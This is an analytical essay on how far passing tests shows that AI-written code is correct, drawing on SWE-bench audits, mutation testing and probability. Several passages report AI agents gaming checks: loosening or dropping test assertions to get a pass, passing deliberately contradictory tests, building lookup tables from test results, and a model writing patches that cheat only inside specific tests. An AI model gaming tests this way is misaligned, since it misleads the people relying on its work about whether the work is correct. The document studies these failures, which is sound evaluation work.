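The easiest assumption to accept about a strong coding model is that it is competent. But a competent author can still write a program that is far from correct. Zhao and colleagues' agent, for example, needed some skill to build its table-based compiler.

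It is harder to assume that the task was understood, because an ill-defined specification may leave nothing definite to understand, or may omit a rule the requester had in mind, as in Haing and colleagues' experiment. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025) attributes some logic errors in model-written programs to misunderstanding the intent behind the code. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) cites an analysis whose categories of model error include misinterpretations and missing corner cases.

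Misunderstandings also make a small difference in code a less reliable sign of a small difference in behavior. The order-keeping program lacks only a sorting step for someone who wants ascending output, but it gives that person the wrong answer for almost every list that isn't already in order.

The premise that a wrong program is close to a correct one came from the idea that programmers try to solve the task and make small mistakes. When test results guide a model's work, the procedure keeps any program that passes, however it does so. If sensible programs still come out more often, that is because the model was more likely to write them in the first place.

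The coupling effect is the least reliable of these assumptions, because optimisation changes which errors remain. Suppose a suite catches 99 of every 100 faulty programs. If a model produces a thousand different faulty programs while trying to pass, about ten will pass, and the procedure may return any of them. Human programmers also revise their code until the tests pass, but they seldom make a thousand attempts.

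Someone can also look for such errors deliberately. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026) gives a model a task, a correct solution and its tests, and prompts it to look for blind spots in the tests, plan a minimal change to the solution, and reason through how the changed program would behave on each test. The resulting fault can be as small as an ordinary slip, but the model chose it after looking for what the tests miss. A suite's success at catching ordinary slips is therefore weak evidence that it will catch these faults.

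Bernot's framework also takes the tests and the oracle as given, but an agent with permission to edit the test files can change both. *Executable but Unfaithful* (2026) found that agents writing and repairing parts of tests may loosen or drop checks, such as how many times one function should call another, to get a pass. Repeated repair made the tests run, but they detected planted faults no better than tests from models without an agent's tools.

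### How far ordinary competence carries over

The main reply to these doubts is that capable models usually write sensible code, because they learned to program largely from human work. Even if a sorting program and a lookup table would both pass the tests, most of the programs a model proposes for this task will be attempts to remove repeats.

Some evidence supports the reply. *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (2025) asked seven models, the newest of them from the GPT-4 generation, to complete code in places where human programmers had made mistakes, and 44% of the bugs they produced were identical to the historical ones. *An Exploratory Study on LLM-Generated Code and Comments in Code Repositories* (2026) cites earlier work that found many of the same mistakes in a model's code as in human code, but also a study that found ten bug patterns unlike human ones. Researchers still rely on the old assumptions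 when models write the faults. For example, *Test vs Mutant* (2026) uses both hypotheses to justify asking a model for faults that change only one line.

But the 44% figure comes from older models completing code, without any search for a passing result. It shows that models can make human mistakes, but not which mistakes survive when tests select the program. The reply is most convincing for a program that a model wrote in one attempt from the task description. After many rounds of selection, the final program depends less on what the model typically writes and more on which unusual programs happen to pass.

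People can check the hypothesis for a particular model and kind of task by reading a sample of passing programs, running them on new inputs such as [3, 1, 3], or counting how many small edits separate each wrong program from a correct one. The sample has to come from programs that passed after the optimisation, because the model also writes many programs that the procedure discards.

This check is harder when the specification is ill-defined, but it is still possible, because we can compare a program with the nearest one the specification allows. The lookup program is far from both the order-keeping program and the sorting program, so it fails the check even if nobody has decided on the order. A good result would apply only to the procedure that produced the sample, and further training against the same tests would be a reason to repeat the check.

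## How much a pass raises the probability of correctness

Testers can rarely be certain of the assumptions that extend a pass to untested inputs, so a pass usually makes correctness more probable without proving it. Doctors have the same problem with medical tests, which can miss a disease or indicate one that isn't there. They measure the strength of a result by its *likelihood ratio*, which for a test suite is

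likelihood ratio = P(pass | correct) / P(pass | incorrect)

The likelihood ratio is the probability that a correct program passes divided by the probability that an incorrect program passes (the false-pass rate). If the ratio is 1, both kinds of program pass equally often, so a pass is no evidence either way. A pass is evidence for correctness if the ratio is above 1 and evidence against it if the ratio is below 1.

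Bayes' rule combines this ratio with what people knew before the tests ran:

odds of correctness after a pass = odds before × likelihood ratio

The odds that the program is correct are the probability that it is correct divided by the probability that it isn't. A probability of 0.6 gives odds of 0.6 / 0.4, or 1.5.

### One suite, two false-pass rates

Suppose a model writes a correct program for 60% of the tasks in a collection. Its correct programs pass the suite 95% of the time (the others fail because a test is too strict or unreliable), and its incorrect programs pass 20% of the time. Of 1,000 programs, 570 of the 600 correct ones and 80 of the 400 incorrect ones pass, so 570 of the 650 passing programs (about 88%) are correct. Equivalently, a pass multiplies the odds of correctness by the likelihood ratio, 0.95 / 0.20 = 4.75, which raises them from 1.5 to about 7.1.

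Suppose that developers optimise the model against this suite until its incorrect programs pass 90% of the time, and nothing else changes. A user still sees the same passing result, but the ratio falls to 1.06 and the probability of correctness after a pass is 0.61, barely above the 0.60 from before the tests ran. A failure is also weaker evidence of an incorrect program, because 43% of failing programs are now correct, compared with 9% in the original case.

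In practice the optimisation would probably change the other numbers too, because training on tests can teach a model to write better programs. If the share of correct programs also rose to 90%, a passing program would be correct with probability 0.90, up from 0.88 before training. The user would have good reason to trust the program, but nearly all of that reason would be that the model now writes correct programs more often, and the final pass would add almost nothing.

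### How the producer changes the weight of a pass

The false-pass rate is an average over wrong programs, weighted by how often a given producer writes each one. A producer here is a person or model together with the instructions and procedure that led to the program. The single test in the running example catches a program that returns its input unchanged, but the adjacent-only and lookup programs pass it. The test therefore has a low false-pass rate for a beginner who often forgets to remove anything, and a rate close to 100% for an agent that builds lookup tables from test results.

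Instructions alone can greatly change how often a model passes tests with an incorrect program. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered the tests of existing coding tasks so that they contradicted the task text. A correct program cannot pass such tests, so the likelihood ratio is zero and every pass is a false pass. On one set of short problems, GPT-5 passed 92% of the time under loose instructions and 1% under strict ones, which told it to stop and report any faulty test. These rates probably overstate the false-pass rate on ordinary tasks, where a model can also pass with a correct program. The wording did not significantly change scores on the original tasks, so those scores would not have revealed its effect on false passes.

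More capable producers can also make errors that are harder to catch. *Variation in Verification* (2025), cited by Gupta and Joshi (2026) in *Checking the Checkers*, reports that a model judging answers without a reference solution rejected 68% of the wrong answers from weaker models but only 17% of those from stronger ones. The 2025 paper attributes this to strong models carrying an early mistake consistently through the rest of their reasoning, while weak ones contradict themselves. A test suite runs the program and ignores the reasoning, so its false-pass rate need not rise as steeply with the producer's capability.

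Producers differ in how often they write correct programs and in how often their wrong programs pass, so a user needs both rates to interpret a pass. The table gives the probability that a passing program is correct, assuming 95% of correct programs pass.

| Share of incorrect programs that pass | 20% correct before testing | 60% correct before testing | 90% correct before testing |
|---|---|---|---|
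| 1% | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.999 |
| 5% | 0.83 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 20% | 0.54 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| 50% | 0.32 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| 90% | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.90 |

Code from a strong producer that passes a nearly useless suite is more likely to be correct (0.90) than code from a weak producer that passes a fairly strict suite (0.83).

The probability that a patch is correct before testing can be far below 20% if a tool tries a large number of patches. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study of two such tools, in which the incorrect patches that passed outnumbered the correct ones by orders of magnitude. If one candidate in 1,000 is correct and only 1% of the incorrect ones pass, a passing patch has only a 9% chance of being correct.

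Wu and colleagues recommend reporting, with every claim of correctness, where the tests came from and whether the tests or their results were visible while the system searched for a patch. Without this information, a reader cannot tell which row of the table applies.

### Why more tests may not help

Passing a long test suite would be very strong evidence of correctness if each test were an independent check. *B4* (2024), a method for choosing among programs when some of the tests may be wrong, makes roughly this assumption. It assumes that correct programs always pass correct tests, that incorrect programs pass each correct test with a fixed probability, and that the results are otherwise independent. If that probability is one half, an incorrect program has a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing ten correct tests, so the likelihood ratio is 1,024.

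With a similar majority-voting model, Shi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *CVeDRL*, calculate how reliable model-written tests have to be when the program that passes the most suites wins. The required probability p that a test's expected answer is right is

p ≥ (1 + √((2/M) × ln(N × (1 − q)/(1 − q′)))) / (1 + c)

Consider a case with ten candidate programs (N), 100 suites (M), and tests that run 80% of the program's branches (c), where any one candidate has a 0.6 probability of being correct (q). For the winner to be correct with a probability of 0.95 (q′), about 72% of the expected answers have to be right.

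But some wrong programs are harder to catch than others. If all the tests use ascending lists, the adjacent-only program passes every one. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) therefore gives each wrong answer its own probability of passing a check, and for some answers that probability is close to 1. Suppose 95% of wrong programs have a 50% chance of passing each test, while the other 5% pass everything the test author thinks of. Ten tests then let through 5.1% of the wrong programs, so the likelihood ratio is just under 20, and more tests from the same author can't raise it above 20.

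### Two readings of one specification

So far "correct" has had a single meaning. Now suppose the unique-elements task has two equally likely readings, original order and ascending order, and that the test author and the user each choose one independently. The author adds a test with the input [3, 1, 3]. The program that keeps the original order returns [3, 1], so it passes only if the author chose original order.

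| Author's reading | User's reading | Does the order-keeping program pass? | Is it right for the user? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original order | Original order | yes | yes |
| Original order | Ascending | yes | no |
| Ascending | Original order | no | yes |
| Ascending | Ascending | no | no |

All four rows are equally likely. The program passes in two of them and is right for the user in one of those two, so the probability that it suits the user is one half before and after the pass. The pass therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1 for the user's reading, but if these are the only two possible programs, it proves that the program fits the author's reading.

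If the author is the user, the two middle rows disappear. The program then passes only when it is right for the user, so a pass proves that it is. If the author instead shares the user's reading with probability s, the likelihood ratio is s / (1 − s), so a 90% chance of agreement gives a ratio of 9.

This assumes that the test author's interpretation of the task is independent of the one used in the program. When one model writes both the program and the test, it may interpret the task the same way both times, and the program will then pass whether or not that interpretation matches what the user meant. The likelihood ratio is then 1, even if the model usually interprets tasks correctly. Wu and colleagues warn that a new test can check more behavior while still relying on the interpretation that produced the faulty patch.

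A pass can still help rule out programs that are wrong on both readings, such as the adjacent-only program. In the earlier example, 60% of the model's programs are admissible. Suppose half of these follow each reading. As before, 95% of the programs that match the author's reading pass, and so do 20% of the inadmissible programs. Programs that follow the other reading fail. After a pass, the probability that the program matches the author's reading is 0.78. The probability that it matches the user's reading is half of that, 0.39, up from 0.30 before the test. Even a perfect suite by the same author could not raise this probability above 0.5.

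*Skeleton Coding* (2026) proves a more general limit of this kind. If some unacceptable programs pass every test that the acceptable ones pass, testing does not change the relative probabilities of the two groups, so there may be no finite number of tests that gives a user the confidence they want.

### Mayo's severity requirement

Not everyone accepts the likelihood ratio as a full account of evidence. In *Severe Testing*, the philosopher of science Deborah Mayo (2026) argues that data support a claim only if the claim has passed a *severe* test. To pass one, the claim must agree with the data and, with high probability, "would not have passed the test so well" if it were false.

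For a suite that either passes or fails a program, the severity of a pass is simply

severity = 1 − P(pass | incorrect)

In the first example, it is 0.80 before the optimisation and 0.10 after. Mayo and a Bayesian would therefore agree that the first pass is reasonable evidence and the second is almost worthless.

They also agree about the two readings. When the author and the user choose independently, a program that is wrong for the user fails half the time, so the severity is 0.5, but a program that is right also fails half the time. Mayo notes that she and the statistician Aris Spanos count data as agreeing with a claim only if the data are more probable when the claim is true than when it is false. This pass is equally probable either way, so it does not meet that condition. If the author is the user, a program with the wrong order always fails, so the severity is 1.

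One disagreement is about the probability of correctness before testing, which severity leaves out. For the tool whose candidates are correct once in 1,000, 91% of passing patches are wrong, even though each has passed a test with severity 0.99. Mayo intends severity to measure how well the data have tested a claim, not how probable the claim is, but anyone deciding whether to install a patch needs the probability. Her distinction is still helpful for the strong producer that passes a nearly useless suite, because the program is probably correct but the tests provide almost no evidence of that.

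Retries raise another issue. Mayo objects that evidence measured only by likelihood ratios is the same whether researchers planned when to stop or continued until they got the result they wanted. Suppose a model writes independent programs until one passes. Some program was bound to pass eventually, so by Mayo's standard the procedure is a poor test. A Bayesian using the first example's figures still gets a 0.88 probability that the passing program is correct. Counting programs gives the same answer, because discarding the failures doesn't change the mix of correct and incorrect programs among the passes. That answer depends on the attempts being independent and on 60% being the right figure for this task. A long run of failures is a reason to doubt that figure, so a Bayesian who hears only about the last attempt will be too confident.

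Mayo's other objection is that likelihood ratios often compare a claim with only one alternative. A single white swan strongly favours "90% of swans are white" over "all swans are black", but it hardly tests the first claim against "30% of swans are white". A pass on [3, 1, 3] rules out the adjacent-only program but not a lookup program with a bigger table. Averaging over all the wrong programs avoids this problem but requires choosing a weight for each one. Mayo calculates severity at the false alternative that is hardest to rule out, so a pass on finitely many lists gives the claim "correct on every list" a severity of zero, unless something else excludes lookup tables. The same pass can give high severity to narrower claims, such as "this is not the adjacent-only program".

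Van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers argue in *A Bayesian perspective on severity* (2022), the article Mayo is answering, that Bayesian statistics already rewards severe tests, because specific, risky predictions increase the evidence a test is expected to yield. *Insevere Tests of Severe Testing (iv)* (2022), a post on Mayo's blog, also warns that hypotheses with vague terms pass poor tests easily. For example, "the program returns the unique elements" is vague about order, so on the input [3, 1, 3] both [3, 1] and [1, 3] count as success. "The program returns the unique elements in ascending order" fails if the output is [3, 1], so passing the test is stronger evidence for that claim.

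### Estimating the probabilities

I invented the figures of 60%, 95% and 20%, and users seldom know the real ones. The formula replaces one unknown with three, but people can estimate most of them.

A tester can estimate how often correct programs pass by running the test suite on several that solve the task in different ways. SWE-bench's gold patches can't be used for this estimate because they pass their own tests by construction. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) found that model-written suites accepted only 4% to 44% of correct solutions. Once every suite that rejected a known correct program was discarded, the rest rejected at most 5% of correct solutions.

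Estimating the false-pass rate requires a collection of wrong programs. *AetherCode* (2025) treats a suite as a classifier and measures how often it passes correct solutions and how often it passes incorrect ones. Its own suites passed every correct solution in the collection and failed every incorrect one. The measured likelihood ratio is therefore infinite, but a small collection isn't enough evidence that the true ratio is. If a suite rejects all of 300 wrong programs, its true false-pass rate could still be about 1%.

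*VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen et al., 2026) tested checkers written by 19 models for 222 tasks on valid solutions, ordinary mistakes and deliberate attacks. GPT-6-astra's checkers, which had the best overall score, accepted 67.4% of valid solutions and at most 5.4% of invalid ones. A valid solution was therefore at least 12 times as likely to pass as an invalid one. GPT-5.6-terra's checkers accepted only 56.5% of valid solutions but at most 3.7% of invalid ones, a likelihood ratio of at least 15, so a pass from them is slightly stronger evidence. The ratio for Gemini 2.5 Pro's checkers was about 2. A checker that rejects many good solutions wastes work, but its passes can still be informative. In *SpecGuardBench* (2026), agents' checks missed violations on 18% to 35% of tasks and rejected valid programs on 15% to 27%, which gives a ratio between 2 and 5.

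The researchers selected the incorrect solutions used in these benchmarks, but a user needs to know how often incorrect programs from their own producer pass. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* makes this point because the errors a model tends to make may be the ones a check tends to miss. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, sampled 16 programs per task from a small model before training it, and counted those that passed the task's few original tests but failed a suite of about a hundred others. The count predicted well which tasks would produce false passes during training (a rank correlation of 0.80). In these small models the false-pass rate didn't grow over 400 training steps, so optimisation does not always make a pass weaker evidence, as it did in the first example. When Zhang audited the suspected false passes from training, only about 48% were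 wrong, so treating the larger suite as the truth would have roughly doubled the estimate.

Having competent people judge a random sample of passing programs from the finished procedure is often easier than estimating the three separate figures. If 44 out of 50 are correct, the probability that a passing program is correct is about 0.88, with a plausible range of 0.76 to 0.94.

The chance that the test author and the user interpret the specification the same way is harder to estimate. A rough guide is the share of expected outputs on which two people agree when they work independently from the same text, though a particular user may disagree with both. Users can compare their own interpretation with the test author's by checking whether they wanted [3, 1], the expected output in the test for [3, 1, 3].

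## Test coverage and the wrong programs that pass

To estimate a suite's false-pass rate, testers need a collection of wrong programs, which few have. Many instead report *coverage*, a measure of how much of a program, or of its possible inputs, the tests exercise. Measuring code coverage takes almost no extra effort, because a tool can record how much code runs during an ordinary test run.

### Lines, branches and inputs

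*Line coverage*, also called statement coverage, is the share of a program's executable lines that at least one test runs. *Branch coverage* is the share of decision outcomes that the tests produce. An "if" statement has two outcomes, and a test in which the condition is true may run every line without trying the false outcome. *Input coverage* is the share of possible inputs that the tests include. If the possible inputs are unlimited, the tester divides them into classes, and input coverage is the share of those classes that the tests include.

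The adjacent-only program from the running example could look like this in Python:

```python
def unique(items):
    result = []
    previous = None
    for item in items:
        if item != previous:
            result.append(item)
        previous = item
    return result
```

The single test, which requires [-2, 4, 6] for [-2, 4, 4, 6, 6], runs every line. The condition is false for the second 4 and the second 6 and true for the other items, so branch coverage is also 100%. The program passes, yet it wrongly returns [3, 1, 3] unchanged because it compares each item only with the previous one. A coverage tool can't detect that the comparisons with earlier items are missing. The lookup program reaches full coverage even more easily, because its body can be a single line that finds the list in a table.

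Input coverage works better if the tester divides the lists into classes as Weyuker and Ostrand proposed, because it then shows that the class containing [3, 1, 3] has no test. But the tester has to think of distinguishing adjacent repeats from separated ones, and line and branch coverage don't help with that.

A test can also run a line without checking its result. A test that calls the function on [-2, 4, 4, 6, 6] and ignores the answer has the same 100% line and branch coverage, and any program that doesn't crash will pass it. Similarly, Wu and colleagues point out that a test may reach a line changed by a patch without checking the behavior that the change affects.

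### How well coverage predicts fault detection

Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026) review the earlier research in *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*. Early studies of small programs with real faults generally found that suites with higher coverage caught more faults. Later researchers, short of real faults, planted artificial ones in correct programs. Chekam and colleagues objected that naturally faulty code differs from a correct program with one planted fault. A more recent study of developer-written code found that suites with high coverage don't necessarily detect faults well.

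Hamidi and colleagues then asked the same question about code written by models. Five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote 233,300 programs for tasks from four Python benchmarks. Half of the prompts were the original descriptions, and half were versions that other researchers had deliberately made ambiguous or incomplete. A program counted as faulty if its output differed from the reference solution's on any test in an enlarged collection, and 73,785 programs were faulty. Most of these faults were easy to expose. Hamidi's team discarded every fault that more than a quarter of the tests exposed, then kept only the one that was hardest to expose for each model and task, which left 6,066.

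A model then wrote tests for each faulty program. The researchers repeatedly built small suites by drawing from these tests at random, keeping a test only if it raised coverage, until the suite matched the coverage of the whole collection. A test *triggers* a fault if it runs an input on which the faulty program and the reference differ, and *detects* the fault if that test also fails. Suites built for line coverage triggered 32.9% of the faults and those built for branch coverage triggered 38.9%, but both detected only 1% to 2%.

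Most of the gap comes from the tests' expected answers. The model could see the faulty program while writing its tests, and earlier work had found that models in this position tend to record whatever the program does as the right answer. When Hamidi and colleagues hid the code and gave the model only the task description and the inputs that trigger the fault, detection improved by about 6.6 points on average.

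Ordinary testing probably catches more faults than these figures suggest, since the researchers had removed the easy ones. They also counted every difference from the reference as a fault, even for prompts they knew were vague, so some of the "faulty" programs are presumably admissible. Choosing the hardest fault for each task may make this worse, because programs often differ only on unusual inputs that the description doesn't cover. The gap between triggering and detecting faults is more convincing, since it shows that a suite can run an input that triggers a fault and still pass the program.

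### Mutation testing

Mutation testing checks whether any test would fail if the code were different. The order-keeping program is a convenient example:

```python
def unique(items):
    result = []
    for item in items:
        if item not in result:
            result.append(item)
    return result
```

The tester starts with a program that passes its test suite. A tool makes many copies of the program, called *mutants*, each with one small change, and the suite runs on every mutant. If at least one test fails, the suite has *killed* the mutant; otherwise the mutant *survives*. Some mutants are *equivalent*, meaning they behave like the original on every input, so no test could kill them and the tester excludes them. The *mutation score* is the fraction of non-equivalent mutants that the suite kills. Finally, the tester examines the survivors and writes tests to kill them.

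| Change to the order-keeping program | Output on [-2, 4, 4, 6, 6] | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Keep an item only if it is already in the result | [] | killed |
| Keep every item | [-2, 4, 4, 6, 6] | killed |
| Stop the loop one item early | [-2, 4, 6] | survives |
| Compare each item only with the last one kept | [-2, 4, 6] | survives |
| Sort the result before returning it | [-2, 4, 6] | survives |
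| Count the item's occurrences in the result and keep it if there are none | [-2, 4, 6] | equivalent |

The mutation score is 2 out of 5, or 40%, although line and branch coverage are both 100%. One mutant compares each item only with the last one kept, so it behaves like the adjacent-only program. A second test, requiring [3, 1] for [3, 1, 3], would kill both this mutant and the sorting mutant. The mutant that stops early would still survive, because the last item of [3, 1, 3] is also a repeat.

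The mutation score depends on which mutants the tool makes. Traditional tools make mechanical edits, such as replacing a plus with a minus, and might never produce the adjacent-only program. The score also measures the tests only against the program the tester has. If that program is the adjacent-only one and someone has stored [3, 1, 3] as the expected output for the input [3, 1, 3], the suite can kill every mutant and still accept the error. In Hamidi and colleagues' study, suites built to kill mutants triggered 32.2% of the faults, no more than suites built for line coverage, and also detected only 1% to 2% of them.

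The same idea works on outputs. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) corrupted the correct results for 40 scientific computing tasks in 780 ways, for example by adding noise or replacing numbers with "not a number". For 35 of the tasks, the checks accepted no result that was clearly wrong beyond their stated precision. The checks for one of the other five covered only the number of rows and the smallest value in each table, so they gave full marks even when all the locations the task asked for were missing.

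### What a surviving change can reveal about the specification

In an essay on Karl Popper's philosophy of science, the software-testing researcher Alex Groce considers a program that passes its tests and that its author believes is correct. Groce argues that if someone changes the program's behavior and the tests still pass, the author has to accept at least one of three conclusions: the test suite is incomplete, the specification is incomplete, or the program and the specification are both wrong.

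The mutant that stops the loop early is wrong on any reading of "Return the unique elements in a list", so its survival shows a fault in the suite. The sorting mutant satisfies that sentence as well as the original does, so its survival shows that the specification doesn't specify an order. A mutant can also survive when the specification is wrong. For example, a program might follow the rule "A year is a leap year if it is divisible by 4" and have tests for 2023 and 2024. A change that adds the rule about century years passes both tests and makes the program correct.

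Mutation testing can therefore help find where a specification is ill-defined, even though its usual purpose is to judge the tests. For each surviving mutant, the tester can ask the requester whether the change matters. Groce notes that an incomplete specification may be harmless ("genuine room for variance") or may be a hole in the author's idea of correctness. If the requester doesn't care about order, the tester should leave the sorting mutant alone. A tester who wants a score of 100% will kill it anyway, with a new test that rejects admissible programs.

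### Stronger tests for old benchmarks

Researchers have used extra tests to audit coding benchmarks since at least 2023, when EvalPlus gave the HumanEval exercises about 80 times as many tests. A model wrote some inputs, a program altered them to produce many more, and the reference solutions supplied the expected answers. The larger suites exposed errors that the original tests had missed. *SWE-Bench+* (2024) audited SWE-bench by hand, examining the passing patches of a single agent based on GPT-4, and found that some were wrong. However, reading patches doesn't produce tests that can be run on other agents' work.

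*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to write additional tests for SWE-bench tasks. When an agent's patch and the gold patch gave different results, two of the researchers examined the case to decide whether the original tests were at fault. They found inadequate tests in 26 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Agents had submitted 584 passing patches for those 26 tasks, and the new tests rejected 92 of them, or 15.7%. The rate among passing patches for all 500 tasks would be much lower. The study's headline figure of 345 wrong patches also includes results from a second set of 300 tasks and patches that SWE-bench had accepted because its scoring script parsed the test logs incorrectly.

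In one of these tasks, the goal was to make the plotting library seaborn handle missing data when fitting a curve to x and y values. In the original test, x and y were missing from the same rows. An agent from IBM dropped the missing values from each column separately, which works in that case. If only x has missing values, the columns end up with different lengths and the patched program stops with an error.

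Some of the same researchers built a more aggressive method in *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026). They collected the 11,041 passing patches that the top 30 agents on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard had submitted by the end of 2025. For each task, GPT-5 wrote new tests from the issue, the gold patch and the original tests, then added tests for any lines connected with the change that were still not covered. In a second stage, GPT-5 wrote mutants of the gold patch, which had to be wrong but still pass the original tests. Three models voted on whether each mutant was relevant to the issue and whether it was equivalent to the gold patch. GPT-5 then wrote another test to reject any wrong mutant that passed the new tests, and loosened any test that rejected an equivalent one.

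The finished suites rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 patches (19.8%), including at least one patch on 251 of the 500 tasks. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it from first place to fifth. The first batch of new tests rejected patches on 190 tasks, the tests added to raise coverage brought this to 198, and the mutation stage brought it to 251. Running more of the relevant lines therefore led to rejections on few additional tasks, at least after a model that could see the gold patch had already written extra tests.

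One example is an issue requesting a change in how the web framework Django passes a database password to another program. Python accepts only text there, and the gold patch converts the password to text first. Twenty-five of the agents' patches left out the conversion and still passed the original test, whose password was "secret". They failed a new test with the numeric password 123456. The issue, as *SWE-ABS* summarises it, doesn't mention numeric passwords, so these patches arguably meet the request as written. Most reviewers would still want the conversion, because a user with a numeric password would otherwise get an error.

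Another rejected patch also contradicts the issue text. Django's issue 16527 concerns a "Save as new" button, which should appear for users who have permission to add objects. The agent's patch showed it only to users who also had permission to change them.

Harder tasks don't necessarily come with better tests. The same method lowered the agents' scores by an average of 16.5 points on 150 sampled tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, where the best agent scored only 45.9%, compared with 14.6 points on SWE-bench Verified.

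### Tests that copy the reference solution

Tests derived from one correct program may also require that program's incidental behavior. Yu, Cao and colleagues had taken precautions against this, including the step that loosened tests when an equivalent mutant failed them. But when they read the new tests for all 500 tasks, they found 53 tasks with tests that only the gold patch's particular behavior would satisfy.

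One of the 53 concerns pytest, a Python testing tool that crashed when displaying certain values. The gold patch fixes the crash by converting each value to text of at most 42 characters. The issue doesn't mention a length, and the conversion function's own default is 240. A new test requires at most 42 characters, so a patch that fixed the crash but kept the default would fail. Checking that the gold patch passes can't catch this kind of mistake, because the gold patch meets the unstated limit.

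The researchers revised or removed these tests before calculating their main results. They also reported the results without the 53 tasks, which leaves 1,683 rejections, or 15.2% of the passing patches. Even after the revision, nearly a quarter of all rejections (501 of 2,184) come from about a tenth of the tasks. These tasks may have had weak tests to begin with, or the revised tests may still be too strict, but the published figures don't show which.

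*SWE-ABS* describes 53 out of 500 as a false-negative rate of 10.6%. Wu and colleagues point out that this is the share of tasks with a faulty new test, not the share of correct patches that the new suites reject. Nobody has measured the share of correct patches rejected. The researchers examined 100 rejected patches and attributed 47 to faulty logic and 35 to incomplete fixes, but they were sorting errors by type and had no category for correct patches.

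The effect on the evidence follows from the likelihood ratio. Adding tests can only shrink the set of programs that pass. After the addition,

new ratio = old ratio × (share of passing correct programs that still pass) / (share of passing incorrect programs that still pass)

If new tests reject half of the incorrect programs that used to pass and a tenth of the correct ones, the ratio in the earlier example rises from 4.75 to about 8.6. If they instead reject 60% of the correct ones, the ratio falls to 3.8, and a pass on the stricter suite is weaker evidence than a pass on the old one. Most strengthened suites probably raise the ratio, but in both cases more correct programs fail, so a failure on the new suite is weaker evidence that the program is wrong.

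Writing a good extra test is also hard. Rajan asked a model to write tests that would block particular wrong patches, and 65 of the 105 tests that gave a clear result failed on the gold patch. The faults included a wrong import path and a check that required the opposite of the documented behavior. A second model judged whether each test blocked its target patch. Of the 61 positive verdicts that could be checked by running the tests, only 31 were right.

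### Different from the reference, or wrong

Many audits look for wrong programs by comparing programs with the reference solution on new inputs, a method called *differential testing*. *UTBoost* assumes that a patch that resolves the issue will pass the same issue-related tests as the gold patch. This assumption fails for the unique-elements task if the reference sorts its output, because a comparison on [3, 1, 3] then flags the admissible order-keeping program along with the adjacent-only one.

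Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, re-examined 877 patches, written by three agents, that had passed SWE-bench Verified. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original pull request changed, so a patch could break something elsewhere without failing. Running each project's full tests exposed 68 such patches. They then used a tool called PatchDiff to compare each agent's patch with the developers' patch. In PatchDiff, a model writes tests meant to pass with one patch and fail with the other. They ran each test 20 times with both patches to exclude unreliable tests. PatchDiff found a difference for 260 patches, including 215 that the full tests had not flagged.

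They then examined 77 of the 260 by hand and judged 22 wrong and 4 correct. They could not decide about the other 51 because the issue didn't specify the detail on which the two patches differed. One of the wrong patches was for the algebra package SymPy, which mistakenly reported imaginary coordinates when a user created an ordinary point in a certain mode. The patch switched off the check in that mode, so SymPy then accepted points whose coordinates were imaginary.

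One undecided patch dealt with a crash when users saved figures from the plotting library Matplotlib. The agent's patch and the gold patch both stopped the crash by leaving out the "canvas", the object that draws the figure. When a user reloads the figure, the gold patch makes the canvas available again, but the agent's patch leaves it empty. The issue doesn't mention what should happen after reloading.

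From this sample, Wang and colleagues estimate that 11% of the passing patches were wrong, which inflated the agents' scores by an average of 6.4 percentage points. That estimate counts none of the undecided patches as wrong, and counting all of them would raise it to about 31%. More testing wouldn't narrow this range much, because the researchers already know how the undecided patches behave. To narrow it, someone would have to decide what behavior is correct.

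Rajan found an even larger gap in training data between how many patches behaved differently from the true fix and how many were wrong. Researchers had created programming tasks by planting bugs in existing projects, then trained a coding model on records of agents fixing them. They kept a record only if the agent's patch passed the task's tests. Rajan compared 873 of these patches with the true fix, leaving out any whose text matched it. One model wrote inputs to try on both programs, and a model then reviewed each patch that behaved differently from the true fix on an input the issue described.

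| Patches examined | Finding | Number |
|---|---|---|
| 877 that passed SWE-bench Verified (Wang and colleagues) | Behave differently from the gold patch on a new test | 260 (29.6%) |
| | Wrong, estimated partly from a sample | about 11% |
| 873 from training data (Rajan) | Behave differently from the true fix on some input | 530 (60.7%) |
| | Behave differently on an input that the issue describes | 169 (19.4%) |
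| | Judged wrong by a model reviewer | 60 (6.9%) |

The reviewer called 91 of the 169 differences harmless, mostly differences in order, formatting or random numbers, and was unsure about 18. In 15 of the harmless cases, the patch followed the issue more closely than the official fix did, so a test copied from the fix would have rejected the better program. A second model, which hadn't seen these verdicts, agreed on 56 of the 60 wrong patches and judged 32 others wrong. The share of wrong patches could therefore be anywhere from 6.4% to 10.5%, depending on whose judgment one accepts, and no person checked the verdicts.

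The same distinction affects Rajan's best-known figure, which measures how easily someone can deliberately get a wrong patch past the tests. Claude Sonnet 4 received the fail-to-pass tests and part of the gold patch for 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks, and had to write patches that passed without solving the issue. It got patches through on 14 tasks, so the first version of the paper, in June 2026, reported a rate of 28.6%. On three of those tasks, however, the only patches that passed matched the gold patch except in trivial details, so the tests had accepted a correct fix. The corrected rate is 22.4%, or 11 tasks.

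Even those 11 are tasks where some passing patch behaved differently from the gold patch. A person who read the patches found clear cheating on 8 tasks. On 4, the difference appeared on an input that the issue mentions. Some patches are wrong by any standard, such as one that changed its behavior only when run inside two particular tests. With the same instructions, the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 succeeded on an average of 57.8% of the tasks over three runs, so the rate depends on the attacker as well as the tests. Careful maintenance doesn't remove the problem. In SWE-bench Pro V2, a version that engineers had spent 404 hours repairing, a patch that an additional verified test rejected still passed the existing tests on 23 of 100 sampled tasks.

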